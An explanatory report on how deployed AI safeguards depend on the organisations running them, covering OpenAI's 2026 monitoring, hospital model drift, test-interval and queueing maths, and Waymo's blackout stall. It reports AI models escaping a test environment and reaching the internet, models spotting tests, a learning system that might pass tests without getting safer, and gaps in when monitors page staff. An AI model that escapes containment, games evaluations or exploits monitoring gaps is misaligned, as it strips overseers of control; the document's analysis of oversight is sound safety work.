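# How the safety of deployed AI systems depends on the organisations that run them

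## What an organisation must supply to keep an AI system safe

Hospitals, banks, taxi services and software companies now run AI systems with protections against harm. Some of these protections are part of the trained model. A chatbot trained to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent will keep refusing when nobody is at work. Many other protections last only as long as an organisation keeps them running. Somebody has to pay for the computers that screen the model's output, and somebody has to read the alerts and have the authority to act on them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have studied this kind of dependence for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it in AI comes from them.

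### Basic terms

A public swimming pool illustrates most of that vocabulary. Spotting a swimmer in trouble and getting them out is a *safety function*, an ongoing task needed to prevent harm. The lifeguard is a *safeguard*, the particular tool or procedure that carries out the function. In an AI system, the function might be catching dangerous instructions before a user sees them, and the safeguard might be a classifier, a program trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. The distinction matters because a safeguard can remain in place after it has stopped carrying out its function, as when a lifeguard falls asleep on the chair.

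*Upkeep* means everything an organisation must keep supplying for a safeguard to work. For lifeguards at a swimming pool, that includes wages, refresher courses, a rota that covers the lunch hour, and permission to clear the water without first finding the manager. For an AI system, it includes updates, staff, computing power, money, and the authority to act, which is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in a budget.

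A *developer* builds and updates an AI model, and a *deployer* puts an AI system to use. If a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters, the firm that trained the model is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is when its employees use its models for everyday work.

The pool, its staff, its rules and the council that sets its budget form a *sociotechnical system*, which is a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations that run it. The lifeguard carries out a *control loop*, which means observing a system, judging its state, acting on it and observing the result. A thermostat does the same without a person. The loop can fail at any step, and in Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, accidents are failures of this kind of control.

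### Protections in the model and protections that someone operates

In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear cyber abuse. It separately lists the detection systems it maintains across its products. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement. Enforcement combines automated and human review and takes account of severity, legal requirements and repeat behaviour.

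A trained refusal persists without staff because it is fixed in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Detection, enforcement, human review of doubtful cases, incident response (finding out what went wrong and containing it) and rollback (returning a system to an earlier version after a faulty update) all need an organisation to operate them. If the organisation stops doing so, they either stop or continue but no longer work properly.

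Trained refusals still need retesting, because the evidence that they work comes from tests on a particular model in particular uses, and either can change. In *How we measure alignment*, a post on checking whether models behave as their makers intend, OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. One reason is that models have become better at spotting artificial details in test environments. A newer model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to an earlier one, which makes the results harder to interpret. Someone therefore has to keep rebuilding the tests, even if there is nothing new to test for.

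A change in how a model is used can also expose failures that existing tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches and released to a limited group of the company's staff. This internal use revealed failures that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Better laboratory testing would have helped, but probably only up to a point. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argued that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

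Developers' written policies recognise the need to some extent. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include a timetable for when and how often to repeat evaluations, in some cases after deployment as well as before. A developer that commits to such a timetable has to provide staff for the later evaluations.

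The table lists eight safety functions in a typical AI service. Who performs each function varies, and a small deployer may buy most of them from outside suppliers.

| Safety function | What it does | Who performs it | What it consumes | If the supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Keeps the model from helping with clear abuse | The model, after the developer's training | Training runs, then retesting for each new model or use | Refusals persist, but nobody knows how well they fit the current use |
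| Filtering inputs and outputs | Blocks or reroutes unsafe requests and answers | Classifiers that the developer or deployer runs | Computing power for every request; fresh examples for retraining | Without computing power, filtering ends; without retraining, it continues and catches less |
| Enforcing account rules | Restricts or closes accounts that misuse the service | Enforcement staff with automated tools | Reviewers' time, legal advice, records of past conduct | Repeat abusers keep their access |
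| Reviewing alerts | Separates real problems from false alarms | Safety and security staff on duty | Paid hours, training, access to logs | Alerts accumulate with no judgement behind them |
| Stopping a system | Halts activity that may be causing harm | Staff with authority, or an automatic control | A working stop mechanism and a clear rule on who may use it | Activity continues while people confer |
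| Responding to incidents | Contains damage and finds the cause | Security engineers, researchers, outside specialists | Preserved records and staff pulled off other work | The cause stays in place and the incident can recur |
| Rolling back updates | Restores an earlier, working version | Engineers who run the service | A stored earlier version, spare capacity, practice | A faulty update stays live until someone builds a repair |
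| Retesting | Checks whether old safety evidence still holds | The developer's test teams, sometimes outside evaluators | New tests, computing power, access to the changed system | Decisions rest on evidence about a different system |

Few of the entries in the last column describe a visible breakdown. A filter that nobody retrains still returns answers, and a neglected alert queue still fills up, so the organisation may get no signal that anything is missing. Designers can make neglect visible by having the system stop when a safeguard fails. OpenAI did this with Control Room, a service it introduced in November 2026 to halt model output in its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that if Control Room becomes unavailable, the system denies every request to run a model, a design engineers call fail-closed. Neglect then stops people's work, and somebody will complain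 within minutes. The drawback is that an ordinary outage also stops harmless research.

### OpenAI's monitoring arrangement in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes one safeguard in enough detail to trace it from detection to decision and see what it requires at each step. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI already had monitors for misbehaviour, but it had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, they were not active on the internal cybersecurity tests where the incident began. OpenAI's decision about where to apply the monitors had therefore left those tests out.

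In the revised system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything doubtful to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the on-duty safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

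The August arrangement therefore allows up to an hour between the first sign of a serious problem and the pause, with 30 minutes to alert and 30 to decide. In that time, the organisation must be able to reach people from three teams, and at least some of them must be able to work through a long machine-generated record fast enough to reach a verdict. They also need the authority to halt an expensive experiment when they only have a doubt. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an engineer who pauses a run and turns out to be wrong has still followed the procedure.

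The rule as OpenAI worded it in August is an expectation placed on staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* went further, reporting that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time. An incident in September showed that the difference matters. A research model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that. But staff did not shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quoted OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Detection and the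 first human response worked, but there was a delay between judging the alert and acting on it.

The monitoring also uses a good deal of computing power. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that the monitors cover, inference being the running of a model to produce output, and it added that the figure varies substantially between workloads. If the monitors cover a share *s* of all the company's inference, the overhead as a fraction of the total is

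overhead ≈ 0.2 × *s*.

Monitoring would cost about 5% of the total if it covered a quarter of inference, and 20% if it covered all of it. The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not disclosed *s*, the share it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the full cost. A spokesperson said the company treats the cost as internal research and will not pass it on to customers, which means the money comes from the same budget as the research that the monitors slow down. The 20% excludes the salaries of staff who respond to alerts and the engineering work of moving research into more secure environments, which OpenAI said had brought great cost and delay.

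The company kept expanding its monitoring through the autumn. In August it covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) and evaluations, wherever these involved tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol, as well as all tool use by Astra, a more capable model then in development. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that by late October it extended to all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, puts most internal and external deployment of its frontier models under monitoring, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before outside release. Expanding monitoring raises *s*, and the reviews need people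 qualified to say no.

Automated monitors cover more activity than staff are on call to respond to. Diario TI reported in the autumn that false alarms kept OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all monitored activity. Only alerts from frontier training could page someone at any hour. Alerts from other monitored traffic paged staff during working hours, and the company had switched off paging for internal Codex use. Knowing that monitors cover an activity is therefore not enough to tell whether a person will respond to an alert, or how soon.

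OpenAI has been automating some of this work. By October some critical alerts could pause the affected work automatically, and the company was building a control to pause activity when nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In November it added Control Room, which cut the time between a stop order and the end of model output to at most 35 seconds. OpenAI built Control Room into the central system that runs the models because it considered individual research programs too scattered and too often changed to hold a critical protection. In September's case, Control Room would have removed the dependence on each program's own shutdown, but people would still have had to decide whether to give the order. Control Room also adds paperwork, because people must now write and approve a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough, for every research job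 in which a model acts as an agent.

### Four kinds of upkeep

The arrangement depends on updating, staffing, acting on warnings, and coordination between organisations, and other AI safeguards need the same four in different proportions.

Safeguards need updating to stay matched to the system they protect. OpenAI found that monitors built on Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two sibling models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that part of the advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol. An organisation that replaces the model in a monitor therefore has to tune and test the monitor again.

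An organisation must have people on duty whenever an alert needs judgement that the automated stages lack. False alarms take up reviewers' time just as real incidents do, so a more sensitive detector can leave the organisation worse protected if the number of reviewers stays the same.

To act on warnings, an organisation's staff need authority, a rule for doubtful cases and a working stop mechanism. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from late September, argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the proposed practices included alerts to an on-call person together with automatic pausing.

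Once outside organisations use a model, they and its developer need to coordinate on safety. NDTV Profit reported that when monitors flag outside use of OpenAI's most capable models, the system does not routinely send the case to OpenAI's own reviewers. It can pause the conversation where the product supports that, and business customers can arrange for alerts to go to their own security teams. The customer has to set up those alerts and assign someone to review them. If a hospital or a bank has not done so, the monitor may correctly detect a problem that no one at either organisation looks at.

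## Updating safeguards as models, users and attacks change

A safeguard can become less effective even when an organisation staffs it fully and somebody reads every alert. A classifier stays the same after training, while the model it guards, that model's users and their requests keep changing. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called maintenance a major AI risk that organisations often overlook. Cummings gave the example of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that expanded into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses.

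### Why an untouched safeguard gets worse

The most general cause is data shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use, which makes the system perform worse. They give several examples from hospitals. A routine update to the records software can change the definition of a variable, and a model that relies on it then gives wrong predictions. An urban hospital that buys rural practices acquires patients unlike those in the training data. When a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms come in for tests. A chatbot's filter has the same problem if its developer trained it on short typed questions and the service later accepts uploaded contracts.

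Replacing the model behind a safeguard has a similar effect, but the organisation makes this change itself and knows when it happens. A new model phrases its answers differently and can do things the old one couldn't, so a filter tuned to the old model's output may miss more or block more. The same applies to a monitor that is itself built on a model, as OpenAI's experience with its instructions for Sol showed.

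People also learn a safeguard's gaps, whereas a patient's fever doesn't change in response to a hospital's prediction model. A person whose request a filter has blocked can try again, and anyone who succeeds can tell others. A growing share of the harmful requests will then be of the kind the filter misses, even if the filter performs as well as it did at release on each kind of request.

### Two hospital models in 2020

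Hospitals have published more than AI companies about deployed models that got worse, and two American cases from the pandemic are unusually well documented.

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 triggered an alert, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's clinical AI committee switched them off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, attributed the problem to data shift because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a pattern that used to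 suggest sepsis now often had another cause.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

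Such a change is easy to miss in a simple count of alerts. One week after the first case, the hospitals were getting 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the week before, because beds were emptying. But the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 11%, and a week later it was 15%. A committee tracking that share could have started asking questions a week or two before the nurses complained.

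The evidence that the model had become less accurate is weaker than the letter suggests. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they pointed out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The pause was defensible either way, since nurses can't use a warning system that goes off for a fifth of all patients, but it left the hospital without automatic sepsis warnings. Michigan later resumed using the same model until Epic's revised version replaced it in late 2024.

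The opposite happened at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Since January 2019 a model there had estimated each cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk was 10% or more, the system prompted the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. It compared the period before March 2020 with June to December of that year, leaving out the first months of the pandemic as a transition.

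Parikh and colleagues found that the share of patients who died within 180 days whom the model had flagged fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. This share, the true positive rate, was the most important measure. The patients' age, other illnesses and death rates were similar in both periods, but they were having fewer laboratory tests, and telemedicine had gone from almost nothing to 26.4% of appointments. The model gave an average risk of 1.5% where no laboratory test preceded the appointment and 14.0% where one did. Before the pandemic, a patient without recent tests was probably one whose doctor saw no need for them, but in 2020 it could equally have been a very ill patient who was avoiding the clinic.

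No nurse or doctor at Penn seems to have reported the decline. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reported that a routine technical check revealed it, and Parikh said that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The article put the decline at 7 percentage points, which is close to the fall in the share of appointments the model flagged (35.0% to 28.2%) but well below the 16.5-point fall in its true positive rate. At Michigan, people annoyed by too many alerts complained within weeks. Doctors have nothing to complain about when a prompt never appears, so an organisation will find that kind of failure only if it has assigned someone to look for it.

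Whoever monitors a model also needs the right measure. The later journal version of the Penn study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reported that calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) and overall discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk) did not decline markedly. A team that tracked only those two measures would have concluded that the model was fine. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of deaths after surgery, found that discrimination barely changed in some of its models while the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms got drastically worse.

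### The update cycle

Restoring a safeguard takes five steps: detecting the gap, collecting examples of it, retraining or rewriting the safeguard, testing for new errors, and releasing the result.

Detection depends on two groups. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report when a model's output conflicts with their own judgement, and ask a governance committee to watch the statistics and any change in the software that feeds the model. In an AI service, the people who review alerts and answer users' complaints fill the clinicians' role, and data analysts fill the committee's. Detection can be slow because true outcomes arrive late. When Penn's model made a prediction in June 2020, nobody could fully score it until December. Inputs are available at once, though, so a weekly count of appointments without laboratory tests would have shown the change much sooner.

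Collecting examples requires people who can tell a miss from a correct result. For a sepsis model, these are doctors who review charts. For a filter against dangerous instructions, they are specialists who can judge whether an answer would have helped someone do harm, and there may be few of them. The organisation then has to decide whether future conditions will resemble the new data. Penn's risk scores began to return to normal towards the end of 2020, so a model retrained on data from that summer might have reached the clinics just as the summer's conditions were ending.

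Machine learning engineers do the retraining. Sometimes they can avoid it by moving the alert threshold or, where the safeguard is a language model, by rewriting its instructions, which may take an afternoon. Retraining can fail even when the engineers know what changed. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025) studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. They identified the inputs that had shifted during the pandemic and retrained the model without them, but its performance declined just as much.

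Evaluation staff, ideally people who did not build the update, test it for new errors. A filter retrained to catch more harmful requests will often block more harmless ones too, so testers need to run the old and new versions on the same cases. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest first running a model in a new setting with its output hidden from clinicians. This work is slow; KFF Health News reported that Stanford took eight to ten months and 115 hours of labour to audit two models for fairness and reliability. One person working full time could do 115 hours of work in about three weeks, so most of the delay was probably spent waiting, perhaps for data or approval.

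Operations engineers release updated safeguards, but how quickly the updates reach users depends on who runs the model. A developer that hosts its own model can switch every user to a new filter in a day, and switch them back. A hospital has to install the new version, adjust it to local patients and retrain its staff. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't update the copies other people have downloaded.

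### The cost of testing rarely and repairing slowly

Reliability engineers have a formula for protections whose faults stay hidden until someone tests them, such as an emergency valve that normally stays open. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it in teaching material on safety equipment. Let λ be the fault rate, the average number of faults per year, and let *T* be the time between tests in years. If the protection was working at the last test, the probability that it has failed by time *t* afterwards is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The average of that probability over the whole interval is the expected share of time out of order, *U*:

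*U* = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

When λ*T* is small, this is close to λ*T*/2. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

If the system keeps running without protection during repairs, which take *R* years on average, the share of time it is unprotected rises by (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) × *R*/*T*, or roughly λ*R*. The table applies both formulas to a safeguard that develops one hidden fault every two years on average (λ = 0.5).

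| Time between tests | Share of time out of order, with instant repair | Days per year | Share if each repair takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | 1.7 | 4.6% |
| One month | 2.1% | 7.5 | 6.1% |
| Three months | 6.0% | 22 | 9.9% |
| One year | 21.3% | 78 | 24.6% |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests cuts the time a fault goes undetected by about nine tenths. With monthly tests and month-long repairs, the safeguard is out of order 6.1% of the time, and for two thirds of that time the organisation already knows about the fault. Weekly testing would reduce this downtime by another 1.5 percentage points, while halving the repair time would reduce it by 2. An organisation in that position should probably hire engineers to fix faults before it pays for more tests.

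Regular testing is hard to defend in a budget partly because, at this fault rate, a monthly test will pass about 23 times on average before it finds a fault.

In *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a nuclear engineering lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Golay (2005) also accounts for faults that the test never checks for. If such a fault is present with probability *Q*₀, the hidden share rises from *U* to *Q*₀ + (1 − *Q*₀)*U*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a filter has a gap in a language missing from its test set. With monthly tests, the filter would be out of order for at least some users about 12% of the time. Testing every hour would still leave 10%, which only a better test could reduce.

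Golay also shows that testing can be too frequent, because a pump can't be used during a test and staff may reassemble it wrongly. In Golay's worked example, faults occur at a rate of one per 10,000 hours and each test takes 25 hours, so the best interval between tests is about 716 hours, or one month. Engineers can usually test an AI safeguard on a copy while the original keeps running, so the main limits on how often they test are money and staff time. Updating a safeguard still carries a risk like that of reassembling the pump wrongly, because an update meant to close one gap can open another.

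### Where the formula misleads for AI

The calculation holds only if faults arrive at a constant rate, and evidence from hospitals suggests they do not. The Veterans Health Administration's model used data from 2016 and went into service in January 2019. Across 27.8 million yearly records, Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the shift in the data came between 2019 and 2020. By the last year studied, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the model produced an estimated 18,288 more false positives than at the start. An engineer who estimated λ from the years before this shift would have set the test interval far too long.

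The changes that put AI safeguards at risk are often known in advance, such as a new model, a new group of customers or a new tool for the model to use. It makes sense to test safeguards at each of these changes as well as on fixed dates. If a filter is tested only once a year and a new model breaks it the day after a test, it will stay broken for nearly a year.

The formula also treats a safeguard as either working or broken. Penn's model still flagged 42.3% of the patients it should have, so somebody had to decide how low that figure could go before the model counted as broken.

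Attackers cause a bigger problem. *U* is a share of time, and it equals the share of harmful requests that get through only if those requests arrive at the same rate whether or not the safeguard is working. That is reasonable for a valve, since the pressure in a pipe doesn't rise because the valve is stuck. Once one person finds a gap in a filter and tells others, harmful requests concentrate in the period when it is open. If they arrive *k* times as often during that period, the share that gets through is

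*kU* / (*kU* + 1 − *U*).

With monthly tests and instant repair, *U* is about 2%. If news of a gap makes harmful requests 20 times as frequent, about 30% of them get through. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but it shows that a large share of harmful requests can get through even when *U* is low on average. Repair time also matters more than the table implies, because harmful traffic may still be growing while engineers work on the fix.

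A second filter adds less protection if it misses the same attacks as the first. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three sensors that needs any two of them to work. If 10% of faults affect all three sensors at once, those shared faults account for about 87% of the system's failures. Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to share gaps, and every copy of a hosted filter has the same gaps at the same time.

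### How quickly updates reach users

Epic's sepsis model provides some of the best recent evidence on how quickly organisations adopt updated models. Epic released a revised version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it outperformed the original on every measure at every site. Yet in August 2025, nearly three years after the release, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 had switched to the new one.

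Judging by the dates when their data begin, even the four health systems in the study put the new version into service roughly 9 to 24 months after its release, with Michigan last. One reason is that each site first had to tune the model on its own past patients. After tuning, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or overwhelmed its nurses with alerts.

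The delay mattered because the original version performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* evaluated it at two county emergency departments throughout 2023, when the replacement was already on sale. It detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

OpenAI moved much faster in 2026, announcing revised monitoring within weeks of July's escape and adding Control Room by November. It had built both the models and the monitors, ran them on its own computers, and was acting after a public failure. Its timetable shows what a developer can do under those conditions, but is weak evidence of how long an ordinary gap in a product's filter stays open.

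### Systems that keep learning after release

The models discussed so far change only when somebody releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use. It noted in January that the technique had not reached frontier models at scale. Smaller, related systems do exist. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that track their own accuracy and update themselves, which automates much of the update cycle.

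In a general-purpose model, later learning can weaken the training to refuse harmful requests because it alters the same weights. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Users sometimes object to a refusal, and most who do have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to give way to objections, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to relax the rules. Test results from the month of release then no longer describe the current model. In the formula, the fault rate depends on how much the model has learned since its last test, so an organisation would have to set the interval between tests by the number of updates.

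A model with fixed weights can also change in use if it keeps a memory between sessions. The Oxford post treats memory as the easier problem, because staff can delete a harmful document but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) are more worried. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, they argue that a system may store something misleading from one conversation and later reuse it as established knowledge, making a temporary error permanent. Their perspective paper presents no new data, and they say the findings they cite do not establish how common such failures are. But deletion is easy only once somebody knows which entry to delete, which again requires a person to check.

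The Oxford post suggests limiting how far a model may change from its tested state, retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit, and keeping logs of what it has learned. These measures would turn occasional evaluation into a permanent service with its own staff and computers. The tests would also need protection from the model, because a system that learns from every interaction can learn from being tested, and may get better at passing without getting safer.

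## Staffing: reviewers, on-call engineers and remote operators

Some safety work, such as retraining a filter, can usually wait a few days, but other tasks need a person within minutes, for instance to judge whether an alert is real or to advise a driverless car that has stopped in traffic. An organisation has to decide in advance how many people to keep on duty. It can easily misjudge this, because waiting times don't change in proportion to the number of staff.

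### Alerts as a queue

A team of reviewers works like a post office with several counters and one line. Alerts arrive, each occupies one person for a while, and an alert that finds everyone busy has to wait. If *n* alerts arrive per hour and each takes *h* hours on average, the *load* is

*a* = *n* × *h*,

which is the average number of people the work keeps busy. Sixty alerts an hour at 10 minutes each make a load of 10. *Utilisation* is the load divided by *c*, the number of people on duty, so a team of 14 with that load is busy 71% of the time.

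If *c* is no larger than *a*, the backlog keeps growing. With more staff the backlog stays finite, but some alerts still wait, because they arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out how often this happens while studying telephone exchanges in the 1910s. The formula, which engineers call Erlang C, gives the probability *P* that a new alert finds everyone busy:

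*P* = *B* / (*F* + *B*), with *B* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*) and *F* = Σ *a*ⁱ / *i*! for *i* from 0 to *c* − 1.

*F* adds up the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one person is free, and *B* does the same for those in which nobody is. The mean wait is then

*W* = *P* × *h* / (*c* − *a*).

The divisor *c* − *a* is the number of people to spare. When it shrinks, *W* grows both because the divisor is smaller and because *P* rises. The table applies the formula to 60 alerts an hour that each take 10 minutes.

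| Staff | Utilisation | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 20 minutes | Time to recover from one hour at double the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71% | 0.4 minutes | almost none | 1.5 hours |
| 12 | 83% | 2.2 minutes | 0.8% | 4 hours |
| 11 | 91% | 6.8 minutes | 9% | 9 hours |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | eventually all | never |

Losing three people from the team of 14 makes the average wait 16 times as long. One alert in 11 then waits more than 20 minutes, two thirds of the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to clear a serious alert. If the team loses a fourth person, it never catches up. A manager looking for savings could still reasonably want to make these cuts, because about four of the 14 have nothing to do at any moment.

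Surges in alerts do more damage than a slightly higher average rate. Fourteen people can handle 84 alerts an hour. If the rate doubles from its usual 60 to 120 for one hour, 36 alerts are left waiting, and the team then clears the backlog at 24 an hour. Eleven people would have 54 waiting and would clear only six an hour. The surge raises the day's average to only 62.5 alerts an hour, so a manager who plans from daily averages will hardly notice it.

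Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently and that anyone on the team can take any of them. Both assumptions usually fail in real safety work, because a single fault can set off hundreds of alerts at once and difficult cases often need a specialist. Splitting the team of 14 into two teams of seven, each with half the alerts, raises the mean wait from 0.4 to 1.6 minutes.

Small teams need far more spare capacity than large ones, which matters for on-call engineers at night. Suppose serious alerts arrive every four hours and take an hour to resolve, on average. A single engineer is busy only a quarter of the time, but the mean wait is 20 minutes because no colleague can take an alert that arrives while the engineer is resolving another. Adding a second engineer cuts the mean wait to about one minute.

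Keeping 14 seats filled day and night takes 2,352 hours of work a week, or 59 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. Driverless-vehicle companies face this problem with the remote staff who advise their vehicles. The driverless-truck company Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, with each person working four days one week and three the next, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to a US senator. Each seat therefore needs four people, and someone else has to cover their breaks, which Aurora tells them to spend away from the workstation.

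### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a severe surge in requests to its remote agents on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. In a blog post over the following days, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog and delayed some of the answers.

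According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so the SFCTA figure probably counts some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

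The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA reported that in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that officials finally got through after the mayor called personally. The hotline exists so that firefighters can get stuck cars moved, and it failed when an unusual number were stuck. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March and took responsibility for the communication failures.

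Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Koopman said Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

Too few agents may not be the whole explanation, though. Waymo later put the number on duty at about 70 worldwide and said a typical exchange lasts seconds. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a half-minute answer, 70 agents could have given them all in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in a very tight burst, or they took much longer than usual, or the same cars sent repeated requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated about poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays spiral beyond what a staff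 shortage would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents helped them mattered. CBS News reported that cars had also lost contact when the mobile network failed, and more agents could not have helped them.

Waymo's fixes fit this broader diagnosis. It gave its cars information about power outages so that they would send fewer confirmation requests, set up a triage system for urgent problems and gave its hotline staff more training. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring, but it removes a human check at some of the intersections where the car's confidence is lowest. Waymo declined to tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond.

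Any changes Waymo made did not prevent another mass stall. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie responded by asking California for statewide standards on how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies.

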